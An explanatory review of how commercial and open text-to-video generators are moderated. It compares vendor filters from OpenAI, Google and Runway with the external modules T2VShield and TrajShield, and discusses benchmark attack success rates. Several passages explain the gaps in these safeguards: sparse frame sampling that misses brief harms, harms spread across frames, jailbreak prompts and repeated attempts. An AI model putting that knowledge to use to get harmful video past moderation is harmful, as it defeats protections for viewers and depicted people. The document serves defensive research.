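# Do add-on safety modules work on commercial video generators, and is the vendors' own moderation enough?

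## How video generators are moderated and how failures are counted

A text-to-video model generates a video clip from a written description, called a prompt. Many such models also accept a starting image. Some, such as Open-Sora, CogVideoX and Wan, are open, meaning that anyone can download the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) and inspect or change them. Others, such as OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance, are commercial and closed, so customers can use them only through the vendor's app or programming interface. All of these systems can produce sexual, violent or deceptive video, so vendors run built-in moderation, which checks prompts, uploads, finished clips and accounts.

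Researchers have built separate safety modules, often testing them first on open models, and some argue that commercial generators need them too. The questions are whether the modules work on commercial generators and whether the vendors' own moderation is enough without them. One approach is to rely on the vendor, another is to put an external module around the vendor's system, and a third is to build the defence into the model so that it cannot easily produce harmful clips.

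### From prompt to frames

Most current generators are diffusion models, which make video by removing noise. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical one into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A large network called a diffusion transformer then starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps, guided by the embeddings and using the same weights each time. It works on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, which needs far less computing than pixels would. Finally, a decoder expands the latent into frames.

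The network learns to do this from real clips that its developers have deliberately spoiled with noise. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, write a clip x₀ after t steps of spoiling as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so that less and less of the clip survives. The network learns to predict ε. To generate something new, the model begins with pure noise and takes away what it predicts to be noise, a little at a time. Some models, Wan among them, predict a slightly different quantity, but the loop is the same.

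At each step, every part of the picture draws on the words of the prompt through cross-attention. *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026), a paper on getting the right number of objects into a clip, explains that the Wan models process patches from all the frames together, linking them to one another across space and time and to the prompt. Halfway through generation, there is therefore a noisy version of the whole clip rather than a finished first half.

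Commercial models can work in much the same way. Google's *Veo* document describes a transformer applied repeatedly to random noise. But the customer only submits a prompt and gets back a clip or a refusal, while the embeddings, partly denoised latents and weights stay on the vendor's servers. Some vendors explain their refusals a little. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, an error message can mean that the input triggered a filter, and fewer videos than the customer asked for means that a filter held back some of the output. With other generators, researchers have to guess. When Miao, Zhu and colleagues, in *T2VSafetyBench*, asked the commercial generator Pika for clips of branded goods, it produced them without the brand marks, and the researchers could say only that this "likely" came from training.

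### Where a safeguard can act

Take a harmless request: "a chef carves a roast with a long knife in a busy kitchen".

Moderation can first check a request before generation, when there is only text. The crudest check is a list of forbidden words. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that blocks any prompt containing a listed word, so if "knife" is on the list, a chef who asks for a clip of someone carving with a knife gets nothing. A text classifier would score the whole sentence and would probably let it pass. A third kind of check has a language model rewrite risky prompts, and the chef might then get a clip in which nobody is carving anything. Blocking a legitimate request and spoiling it in this way both count as over-refusal.

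A safeguard can check a clip while it is being generated. Pang and colleagues trained classifiers on the intermediate results of denoising and stopped the run when the outcome looked unsafe, which cut computing time by up to a factor of ten on large batches of unsafe prompts. Other methods change the model's weights before generation so that it can no longer depict certain things. Ideally, this leaves harmless clips unchanged.

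One simple method in Liang and colleagues' comparison checks the video after it is generated. It runs an image classifier on ten evenly spaced frames and rejects the entire clip if any frame is classified as unsafe. A harmless clip might therefore be rejected because the classifier misjudges one frame, such as a close-up of rare beef. By the time a clip is rejected, the system has already done all the computation needed to make it.

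A vendor can act at any of these points because it controls the whole system. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, for instance, lists checks on prompts, output frames and audio transcripts. An external safety module is a separate component that checks or rewrites prompts, or checks finished videos, without access to the generator's internals. In principle, either the vendor or a company that has built its own product on the vendor's interface could run one. If the other company runs it, the vendor's built-in moderation still applies. The prompt goes through the module and then the vendor's checks, and the video must pass the vendor's output checks before it reaches the module.

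An internal defence changes the generator's weights or its computation while it makes the video. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can install one on an open model, but only the vendor can install one on a closed model. Pang and colleagues also classify defences by the access they need. They call a defence "model-free" if it needs no access to the model's internals, "model-read" if it needs to observe them, and "model-write" if it needs to alter them. In Liang and colleagues' comparison of nine defences, the three that act on the model need access to it, and the six that act on prompts or finished clips do not.

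### Why a clip is harder to check than a picture

Liang and colleagues found that harmful content tends to appear in only a few frames or short intervals, and they count a generation as a violation if even one frame crosses the risk threshold. Their detector cuts clips into segments as short as about five frames, or a fifth of a second at 24 frames a second. Ten evenly spaced samples from a ten-second clip could easily miss a segment that short. Checking every frame would catch it, but in *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes computation on near-duplicates. They also argue that evenly spaced sampling misses critical moments. Their video moderation system first uses a small network to split the video into events, then sends one frame from each event to the main model.

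Checking more frames does not help when no single frame is harmful. Miao and colleagues distinguish three such temporal risks. In a sequential action, the movement is harmful even though each still is harmless. In a dynamic variation, the harm lies in one thing turning into another. In a coherent contextual risk, the harm comes from linking elements over time, such as a run of subtitles. Miao and colleagues give the example of a billboard in Times Square that shows the first half of an obscenity and then the second half.

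The opposite problem arises when a harmless prompt produces a harmful video. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) call this temporally emergent risk in *TrajShield*. Their example is a prompt for two men in a heated argument in a car park, which contains nothing a word list or text classifier would flag. But the model has to fill several seconds with motion, and one plausible continuation of the argument is a fight. A still image from the same prompt could show only the shouting. An output check could catch the punches because they are visible in the frames, but only after the clip has been generated. The car park is therefore harder than the billboard for a prompt check but easier for a frame-based check.

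Zou and colleagues' tests do not show how often innocent prompts go wrong in this way. They took the unsafe prompts for their main tests from existing collections of harmful material, and used everyday prompts only to measure video quality. The mechanism is believable, and the car park example illustrates it, but the tests do not isolate it.

### The rates

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce a video judged harmful. "Attack" is a little misleading, because the request may be just a blunt description of something violent rather than a jailbreak (a request written to get around the safeguards).

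Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a commercial generator. The vendor's filters refuse 30, 20 produce harmless clips, and 50 produce harmful ones. The vendor-only rate, measured with only the built-in moderation on, is 50%. The tester then adds an external module and resends the same requests. This time 20 produce harmful clips, so the with-module rate is 20%. The relative reduction is the drop divided by the vendor-only rate, or (50 − 20) / 50 = 60%.

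The same result can also be reported as a fall of 30 percentage points, and papers do not always make clear which figure they mean. Zou and colleagues report one reduction as 54.36%, which is the difference in percentage points between the rates they measured on the commercial generator Pixverse without their module (70.00%) and with it (15.64%). The relative reduction is about 78%.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Liang and colleagues define the rate as a share of generated videos. Taken literally, that definition excludes the 30 refused requests in the example, so the vendor-only rate becomes 50 out of 70, or 71%. Excluding refusals makes no difference on an open model that never refuses, but it can change the rate substantially on a commercial one.

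Papers often label the starting rate "undefended", which can mislead because the word covers two different conditions. Liang and colleagues use it for Open-Sora and CogVideoX, where it means no filter at all, and also for Pika, Luma and Kling, where they note that the vendor's safety mechanisms are typically in place. The rates for the commercial generators therefore reflect an unknown amount of moderation. A module can look excellent on an open model by stopping obvious requests, then add little on a commercial one because the vendor was already refusing them. It could also do better on the commercial one if it catches what the vendor misses. Results from open models alone can't show which will happen.

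A low failure rate also doesn't always mean good safeguards. Miao and colleagues found that Open-Sora-Plan, another open generator, scored fairly well on misuse of public figures, mainly because many of the faces it generated were unrecognisable. A model can be too weak to do harm, but this protection fades as the model improves.

### The test prompts

Three collections supply most of the prompts in this research.

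T2VSafetyBench, the benchmark that Miao and colleagues built, is the main source of harmful ones. It has 5,151 prompts in 14 risk categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Content | pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content |
| Legal and rights-related | public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, copyright and trademark |
| Societal | illegal activities, misinformation |
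| Temporal | sequential action, dynamic variation, coherent contextual risk |

Some papers cite 12 categories because the first version, which Miao and colleagues posted in July 2024, treated temporal risk as a single category. That version had 4,400 prompts. In the published version, 2,841 prompts come from or build on earlier collections of prompts and images, GPT-4 wrote 1,558, and jailbreak methods produced the other 752. To score a clip, Miao and colleagues took one frame per second, gave the frames to the language model GPT-4o with a definition of the risk, and counted the clip as unsafe if the score exceeded 0.5. Human raters served as a cross-check. One frame per second seems low given the five-frame harms discussed earlier, but Miao and colleagues defended it on the ground that the generators of the time produced only gradual changes between frames. That argument weakens as generators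 produce clips with faster changes.

Hardly any studies run the full set of T2VSafetyBench prompts. Even Miao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, used only 689, citing the computation required and some models' blocking of requests. Liang and colleagues drew 20 adversarial prompts from each category, 280 in all. Zou and colleagues drew 50 from each, 700 in all, and deliberately chose plain unsafe prompts over disguised ones. Two papers can therefore both report a rate "on T2VSafetyBench" after testing quite different prompts.

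Chen and colleagues trained their moderation model, SafeWatch, on a dataset of the same name. It contains more than two million real and AI-generated clips in six categories (sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism). People who test video generators use descriptions of the harmful clips as prompts. These descriptions tend to state the harmful content openly, and Liang and colleagues warn that some defences may pass this test trivially because nobody wrote the descriptions to get past a filter. The samples are also small. Liang and colleagues used 50 descriptions, as did Zou and colleagues, so one clip changes the measured rate by two percentage points, and when the rate is near 50%, the margin of sampling error is about 14 points either way.

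Both teams drew 300 descriptions of ordinary activities from MSVD, the harmless set, to find out how much a defence worsens results for legitimate users. They measured how well the clips match the prompts and how smoothly they run, and Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the clips resemble real footage. None of these measures is a count of refusals. Everyday prompts are also an easy test of over-refusal, which is most likely when a harmless request looks harmful, like the chef's. Chen and colleagues did collect harder cases for SafeWatch, using borderline videos that people readily recognise as safe but that can mislead a moderation model.

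## The case for relying on the vendor's own moderation

A vendor sees every prompt, upload and finished clip on its generator and knows which account each one came from. An outsider who adds a safety module sees only part of this. The vendor can therefore moderate with more information, and an added module mostly repeats the vendor's checks.

This view doesn't require vendors to prevent every misuse, and they don't promise to. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate as fiction but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as news. No check on the clip alone can distinguish the two uses. OpenAI concluded that trying to prevent every such case was neither practical nor advisable.

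### Which generators are on sale

OpenAI documented Sora's safeguards in detail but has since discontinued the product. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and the API was to close on September 24. In CBS News's *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power as the reasons. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring Sora back.

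Google sells two lines of video models, Veo and the newer Gemini Omni. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* page lists Veo 3.1 as generally available, with retirement no earlier than May 4, 2027. Google announced the latest Omni version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, on November 5, with clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan get it in the Gemini app, and free users can try some of its features in two other Google products (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

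Kling and Seedance were on the market in August. That month, *Sora API終了はいつ* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for developers leaving Sora, named them and Veo as replacements. Runway also sells its own generators and said in September that it would release models for live video in the coming months.

The case for vendor moderation rests on documents from OpenAI, Google and Runway. These documents don't show what Kuaishou does for Kling or ByteDance for Seedance, so anyone relying on Kuaishou's or ByteDance's moderation needs separate grounds.

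### What the vendors run

The first Sora put each request through several prompt checks. One was the classifier for text, images and video that OpenAI also offers to outside developers through its Moderation API. Another was a version of GPT customised to look for deceptive material and third-party content. It considered the prompt and any uploads together, so it could catch a photo and a sentence that were harmful only in combination. This check takes time, so OpenAI ran it while the video was being generated. The company also kept lists of forbidden words and had a language model rewrite prompts to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects in generic terms.

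For the next version, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a further check on finished clips. OpenAI trained a model, called a "reasoning monitor", to reason about its content policies and used it to catch what the prompt checks had missed. OpenAI has continued to use this design since Sora ended. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for its current image generator, describes a similar monitor that checks both inputs and outputs.

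Google filters Veo's inputs and outputs too. Some refusals carry a support code, which customers can look up in a table published by Google Cloud. The table lists twelve categories, including violence, hate, celebrities and third-party content.

Uploads need their own checks because a photo can bring a real person into the clip. OpenAI used Safer, a tool made by the child-protection organisation Thorn, to check Sora uploads against known child sexual abuse material, and reported confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also built a classifier to spot people under 18. Sora refused to animate uploaded images that contained a minor, but allowed text prompts that mentioned one, under much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

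At launch, Sora 2 would not generate public figures from text, and it blocked other real people unless they had opted in through its cameo feature. Veo refuses to generate photorealistic celebrities and, by default, children. Google has also withheld Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an existing video. Google DeepMind said in *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) that it was restricting this feature while it worked out how to release it safely.

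Checks on finished clips can miss brief harmful moments because they may scan only a few frames per second. The first Sora's child-safety classifiers scanned two frames per second, and its check for deceptive election content scanned one. If a harmful moment lasted a fifth of a second, about the shortest segment that Liang and colleagues' detector examines, a scanned frame would fall within it about 40% of the time at two frames per second and 20% at one. Most harmful scenes last longer than that, and the prompt checks may already have stopped the request.

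Some safeguards work only after a clip has left the vendor. OpenAI and Runway attach C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and Google adds a watermark called SynthID. These can help people recognise a clip as AI-generated, but they don't prevent anyone from making a harmful one. OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download clips without the visible watermark after artists told the company that it interfered with their work.

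Vendors can also act against a user's account. OpenAI used user reports, automated monitoring and human review to find patterns of misuse. It could remove videos and penalise or ban users, who had a chance to respond. Runway automatically suspends people who repeatedly break its rules.

### What the published figures measure

OpenAI published figures for some of these checks. It tested the first Sora's under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. The classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, or 97.9%, and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. It did much worse on drawn and animated children, which OpenAI wanted to allow, flagging 323 of 1,050. About one flag in five was wrong, mostly because of these images.

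The test for nudity and suggestive content used about 200 violating samples. Input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the full set of checks stopped 97.59%, a difference of about one sample, so the output checks added almost nothing here. A third test used about 500 synthetic prompts to evaluate the filter for deceptive election content. The filter caught 98.23% of the violations, and 88.80% of its flags were correct.

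OpenAI took thousands of prompts from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and then applied its production checks to the resulting clips.

| Category | Unsafe clips let through | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
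| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |

The checks did worst on violence, where 4.9% of unsafe clips got through. OpenAI's figure is a share of unsafe clips, so it is not an attack success rate, which is a share of harmful requests.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for violent clips and the prompt checks stop 800 of them. If the other 200 requests all produce unsafe clips and the output checks miss 4.9% of those, about ten harmful clips come out, and the attack success rate is about 1%. The real rate could be much lower than OpenAI's figure. But the requests that pass the prompt checks are probably harder to recognise, and the output checks may do worse on the resulting clips than on the average clip.

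There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. OpenAI judged safety by its own policies, and an outside tester with a stricter definition would count some clips that OpenAI allows as unsafe. OpenAI also used what it learned from red-teaming to tune the filters, and it doesn't say whether it kept the test prompts separate. If it didn't, the scores probably overstate how well the filters work.

The share of clips that get past moderation is a poor measure of how often a persistent user succeeds, because users can try again. If every attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful clip. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a vendor may suspend the account before the tenth.

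All this makes OpenAI's figures hard to compare with those of outside testers, such as Zou and colleagues' 70% for Pixverse, which is also a different product.

Google has been vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" with the model's input and output filters on. The *Veo 3 Model Card* says that testing found policy violations and that the company dealt with specific issues before launch. The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash lists several kinds of safety testing but no numerical results.

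### Runway's checks on live video

OpenAI could run slow checks while a customer waited for a clip. Live video has no such wait, because the viewer watches each frame as the model produces it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), a post on Runway's website, explains how the company plans to moderate live video.

Runway first checks the prompt and any uploaded image or video, as it does for ordinary clips, but faster. If the request passes, Runway starts the stream and sends frames from it to a classifier while the viewer watches. If the classifier finds a violation, Runway halts the stream. Runway then checks the whole clip before the user can download or share it. When no single frame shows the harm, as with Miao and colleagues' two-part billboard, this final check can keep the clip from spreading, but the user has already seen it.

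The review during streaming takes less than half a second on average. McDowell puts the viewer's exposure to a violation at less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another. That exposure also depends on how often Runway sends a frame for review, which the post doesn't include. At one frame per second, for example, a violation could stay on screen for almost a second before the classifier received a frame showing it.

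In Runway's own tests, the input check stopped the most problematic requests. Borderline prompts were more likely to pass, and some produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. Runway gave no accuracy figures. When it published the post on September 16, 2026, Runway had designed and tested the system but had not yet released the models that would need it.

The classifier, CoPE-B, comes from another company, Zentropi, which is a public benefit company. Civic Tech Field Guide's *CoPE* entry names Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner as the founders behind the CoPE models. A customer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns 1 if the content matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The customer can change the rules by editing the policy.

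Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained an earlier version to do this by showing it the same content under contradictory policies, with the correct answer changing to match. Memorising which content was bad therefore didn't help, and the model had to learn to apply the policy it was given.

Runway's "built-in" moderation includes CoPE-B, a Zentropi classifier adapted from Google's open model Gemma 4. CoPE-B examines frames without access to the generator's internals, as an external safety module would. It counts as built-in because Runway runs it. OpenAI similarly used Thorn's tools in Sora.

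Runway evidently agreed with advocates of external modules that a separate component could improve its system. But if vendors can adopt good modules themselves, their customers have less reason to add them.

How well this model judges video is unclear. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* card covers the version that accepts images, presumably the one Runway uses, but the published scores are all for text. Averaged over seven kinds of harm, the model caught 84% of violations, and 83% of its flags were correct. It caught 98% of the sexual content but only 56% of the violent content, although its flags for violence were almost always right.

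Zentropi notes that there was no standard public benchmark for classifying images against a customer's own policy. It also advises against using the model for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review. Runway may get better results with a policy it has tuned for its own service, but nobody outside the company can tell without figures from Runway.

### What only a vendor can do

The vendor's clearest advantage is that its filters apply even to people who want to make harmful videos. A module that a business adds to its own product protects only that product, and someone looking for harmful clips can use the vendor's app instead. Some of the vendor's safeguards vary with a business customer's settings or agreement, but no customer can match the vendor's coverage.

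Vendors can also use account history, especially against users who repeatedly try to generate prohibited videos. A module that judges each request separately would treat the tenth attempt like the first, while a vendor can notice the pattern and close the account. But when the generator is built into another company's product, that company may know more about the individual user than the vendor does.

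Only the vendor can change a closed model or withhold one of its abilities. Runway filters its training data and trains its models further to avoid certain kinds of harmful content. Google restricts speech editing, which is simpler because it doesn't need to filter a feature that customers can't use.

Vendors can also update their filters quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that lets the company change safety policies on live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies. This advantage is less exclusive to vendors than the others, since anyone running a classifier that follows a written policy can edit the policy just as fast. Zentropi offers a free text-only version of one such classifier, CoPE-B.

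The main objection to relying on vendors' moderation is that outsiders can't inspect the filters, and vendors can change them without notice. In the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a paying customer, matstops, asked why Veo had blocked a request. The reply listed regional restrictions and general safety filters but didn't settle why that request was blocked. Researchers have the same difficulty. Brand marks were missing from Pika's clips in Miao and colleagues' tests, which could be the result of prompt rewriting like Sora's rather than training.

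A vendor can also change its rules after a customer has come to depend on them. Sora 2 launched with restrictions on uploading photorealistic images of people, and OpenAI warned at the time that its safeguards might change. SecurityBrief Asia later reported that users would be able to animate photos of family and friends if they attested that they had consent, with stricter moderation for those clips. Such changes can make tests of a product out of date, and nobody can repeat a test once the vendor has withdrawn the model. Google discontinued Veo 3.0 in June 2026, as Google Cloud had scheduled.

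OpenAI defends such changes as part of launching cautiously and adjusting as it learns how people use a product. That is reasonable, since people would soon find ways around a filter that never changed. Secrecy also has some value, because red-teamers who worked out what triggered the first Sora's safeguards could use that knowledge to look for ways past them.

Vendors can also point to testing by people outside the development team. Red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from the first Sora, and OpenAI tightened its filters in response. According to Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, a separate internal group runs some of Google's evaluations, using test data withheld from the developers. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model based on the same approach as Safety Reasoner, so outsiders can at least study how a model of this kind applies a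 policy.

These are good answers to the charge that vendors are careless, but weaker answers to the charge that they aren't transparent. The vendor still chooses the testers and decides which results to publish. For Sora 2, OpenAI gave percentages for six categories without the number of clips behind each one. Releasing gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't reveal the policies or thresholds used in a live product either. A business that wants to know how well a vendor's filters handle its own users' requests has to send test requests, count the harmful clips that come back, and repeat the test when the vendor changes something.

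## The case for adding an external module, and how such modules work

A business that runs such a test and dislikes the result can't adjust the vendor's filters, but it controls what it sends to the generator and which clips it shows to users. An external module needs no other access.

Liang and colleagues argue for their module, T2VShield, mainly on the grounds that it handles only the text going in and the video coming out, so it should work with Open-Sora, Kling or future models. After testing commercial generators, they concluded that "plug-in external defense modules are still essential" despite the vendors' own checks. Zou and colleagues make a similar case for TrajShield, which works only on the prompt and needs no training.

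The argument shows that a business can attach a module to any generator, but how much harmful video the module stops depends on how well it predicts what a request will produce. Crude modules predict this poorly. Liang and colleagues tried six simple external checks on CogVideoX, and the best, a word list, only cut the attack success rate from 55.6% to 44.1%. Newer designs use language models to interpret the request.

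### Rewriting a prompt with the help of examples

T2VShield, which Liang and colleagues posted in April 2025, starts by having a language model rewrite the prompt. They mostly used LLaVA, an open model with seven billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. The rewriting has four stages:

1. The model explains what the prompt describes and what its author seems to want.
2. It lists the risky elements and chooses a remedy for each, such as removing it, replacing it or making it more abstract.
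3. It rewrites the prompt using those remedies and leaves the harmless content alone.
4. It checks the new prompt for remaining risks. If the prompt fails, T2VShield refuses the request.

Liang and colleagues' template spreads these stages over nine steps in a single set of instructions. The self-check comes just before the model writes its final sentence, so the model checks its plan rather than the text that the generator will receive. Their pseudocode puts the check after the rewriting, which is safer. In both versions the same model rewrites the prompt and checks the result, so if it misunderstands the prompt at the start, it may well repeat the mistake when it checks.

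The template also makes the model choose one risk label from a list: violence, self-harm, hate, sexual, illicit, dangerous act, transformation or none. No label clearly fits a public figure, a branded character or a fake news report, although T2VSafetyBench has prompts for all three.

For the prompt about a chef carving a roast, the model should choose "none" and return the prompt nearly unchanged. A more cautious model might list the long knife as an unsafe element and remove it. The template specifies a final output of just one sentence, which is enough for the chef prompt but too short for a film-maker's paragraph of scene and camera directions.

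Liang and colleagues found that models given only abstract safety rules often misunderstood what the rewriting was supposed to achieve. They therefore added examples. Their pool contains 143 harmless and 717 harmful clips from the SafeWatch dataset, each with a description. For every clip, they computed one embedding from the description and another from four frames, then measured how similar any two clips were:

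similarity = 0.7 × text similarity + 0.3 × image similarity

Both similarities are cosines, which equal 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If two clips have a text similarity of 0.8 and an image similarity of 0.5, their total is (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.71. T2VShield links two harmful clips, or two harmless ones, when their total exceeds 0.7, so this pair would just qualify. The threshold for linking a harmful clip with a harmless one is only 0.3.

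When a prompt arrives, T2VShield finds the harmful descriptions closest to it, slightly favoring those with strong links to other harmful clips. From each of these, it follows the strongest link to a harmless clip and gives the rewriter both examples. The chef's prompt might bring up a stabbing in a kitchen, paired with an ordinary cooking video. The contrast could help the rewriter recognize the chef's prompt as harmless. But T2VShield retrieves harmful examples for every prompt, even an obviously innocent one, and these could also make the rewriter more likely to treat knives as a sign of violence.

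### Checking the finished clip at three scales

After the generator makes a clip, T2VShield examines the whole clip, as well as overlapping segments of about 15 frames and of about five. An image classifier checks frames from each segment for unsafe content. A second model describes the segment in words, and a text classifier judges the description. If either check finds a violation in any segment, T2VShield rejects the entire video.

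The short segments are meant to catch brief flashes of harm, while the descriptions could help when no single frame shows the harm. A description of the whole video might put together the two halves of the obscenity on Miao and colleagues' billboard, if the model reads the lettering correctly.

Rejecting a clip after a single hit also gives the classifiers many chances to make a mistake. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. Even if the segments don't overlap, the classifiers check the whole video, eight segments of 15 frames and 24 segments of five. A false alarm on any of these 33 inputs is enough to reject the clip.

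None of the checks covers sound, a limitation Liang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters more now that commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.6 produce speech, because a clip of someone calmly delivering a hateful speech could pass every visual check. OpenAI's checks for Sora 2 did include audio transcripts.

### Which parts of T2VShield do the work

Liang and colleagues used Open-Sora and jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench to run an ablation, a test in which researchers leave out parts of a system to see what each contributes.

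| Parts of T2VShield in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain rewriting by LLaVA | 51.1% |
| Plain rewriting and output checks | 42.2% |
| Four-stage rewriting | 44.7% |
| Four-stage rewriting with examples | 29.7% |
| Everything | 22.4% |

Open-Sora's rate with no module was 52.9%, so having LLaVA rewrite the prompts made almost no difference on its own. Splitting the task into stages lowered the rate by about six points. The examples lowered it by another 15, the largest drop from any part, and the output checks lowered it by a further seven.

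These figures are less reliable than they appear. Liang and colleagues' main results give 17.2% for the full module on the same generator and benchmark, about five points better than the ablation. Another comparison in their paper gives 26.3% for four-stage rewriting with examples, rather than 29.7%. With 280 prompts, the margin of sampling error at these rates is about five points either way, so chance could explain the gaps if these were separate runs.

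That other comparison tested different ways of choosing the examples. Choosing by similarity alone gave a rate of 31.4%, using a network of linked harmful examples gave 28.2%, and adding harmless examples to the network gave 26.3%. The last improvement is about five prompts out of 280. Giving the rewriter examples clearly helps, but it's much less clear that the network is worth building.

The choice of language model matters too. The rate was 33.6% with a small, two-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both much larger, the rates were 17.8% and 19.3%, although Liang and colleagues contradict themselves about which model got which score. They had added the examples partly to make the module depend less on the rewriter's ability, but the gap of around 15 points suggests that it still depends on that ability a great deal.

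Language models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so T2VShield would probably rewrite prompts better with a current model than it did in these tests. But a business that chooses a tiny model to save money shouldn't expect to match the published results.

### Predicting what the generator will add

T2VShield's rewriter checks the prompt for risky elements, so it could easily miss the car park argument, which turns into a fight only in the video. Zou and colleagues designed TrajShield, published in May 2026, to predict such developments before the video is generated. It works entirely in text, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 by default.

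The module first separates the prompt into a scene, a sequence of actions and an intent. The scene is two men in a car park, along with any visual style the user asked for. The intent, in Zou and colleagues' example, is to "depict a tense interpersonal confrontation". The actions need a beginning, a middle and an end, but the user supplied only an argument, so the language model has to fill in the rest. It might predict that the men shout, that one squares up to the other, and that they start punching.

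TrajShield then gives each stage up to three scores between 0 and 1. Content risk measures whether the stage is harmful in itself. Transition risk measures whether the change from the previous stage escalates towards harm. Prospective risk measures whether the clip would end in harm if it continued from there. The stage's overall risk is the highest of its scores.

With invented scores, the car park might look like this:

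| Stage | Content | Transition | Prospective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men shout | 0.1 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One squares up to the other | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| They throw punches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the threshold is 0.5, the middle stage is the first to exceed it, so TrajShield rewrites the actions from that stage on. If it averaged the scores instead of taking the maximum, the middle stage would score 0.47 and the module wouldn't react until the punches. Zou and colleagues chose the maximum so that a stage that looks harmless wouldn't cancel out a dangerous escalation.

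Before rewriting the prompt, the module specifies what has to change, for instance that the men must not touch each other. The rewrite keeps the scene, the opening and the intent. The generator might then receive a prompt in which two men shout at each other in a car park, one steps back, and they glare at each other across the bonnet of a car, so the user still gets a confrontation. If no stage exceeds the threshold, TrajShield sends the original prompt unchanged, as it does for the chef who carves, plates and serves the roast.

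The prospective score could make TrajShield rewrite more than this example suggests. If a fight is predictable from the first shout, the opening should arguably have a high prospective risk too, and TrajShield would then rewrite from the beginning instead of keeping the opening. How much of the user's idea remains therefore depends on the threshold and on how readily the language model predicts harm.

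Keeping the scene fixed makes sense for the car park, where the harm lies in what the men do. It is harder to see how this stops clips of public figures or branded characters, who are part of the scene. Zou and colleagues say the module copies the scene word for word, yet the attack success rate for public figures on Veo fell from 84% to 10% with TrajShield. Either the language model doesn't always copy the scene exactly, or changing what the person does is often enough for the clip to count as harmless.

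Zou and colleagues ran their ablation on Kling, using T2VSafetyBench. For disturbing content, the full module's rate was 18%. It rose to 48% without the separation into scene, actions and intent, to 70% without the risk prediction, and to 78% without the final rewriting. Kling's own rate was 74%, so the module did not help in this category without the rewriting. Removing the rewriting also raised the rate for violence from 22% to 68% and for illegal activities from 20% to 68%. The risk prediction mattered most for disturbing content and for gore, where removing it raised the rate from 20% to 60%.

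In a few categories, the module without its rewriting step did worse than no module. For harmful sequences of actions, the rate was 64%, compared with 28% for Kling alone. For harm that comes from linking elements over time, it was 72%, compared with 42%. The incomplete module may have sent Kling a prompt that spelled out the harmful actions, including steps the user had left vague. Different test conditions could also have produced the gap. If the first explanation is right, a business using TrajShield should have it refuse the request whenever the rewriting fails, rather than pass on whatever text it has at that point.

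TrajShield seems to depend less than T2VShield on which language model runs it. On Kling, the average rate across all 14 categories ranged only from 16.4% with GPT-4o to 19.9% with Kimi K2, and DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast fell in between. But all five are large or fairly capable models, and a two-billion-parameter one might do much worse.

The models' averages are similar, but their rates in some categories differ widely. With Kimi K2, the rate was 16% for gore and 18% for public figures; with Grok 4 Fast, it was 42% and 2%. A news company concerned about fake videos of politicians and the maker of a children's app concerned about gore might therefore sensibly choose different models for the same module. With 50 prompts per category, though, only the larger differences deserve much weight.

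TrajShield's structure appears to help even when the language model is good. When Zou and colleagues had a language model simply rewrite unsafe prompts, the rates on three commercial generators were 31% to 52%, compared with 16% to 21% for TrajShield.

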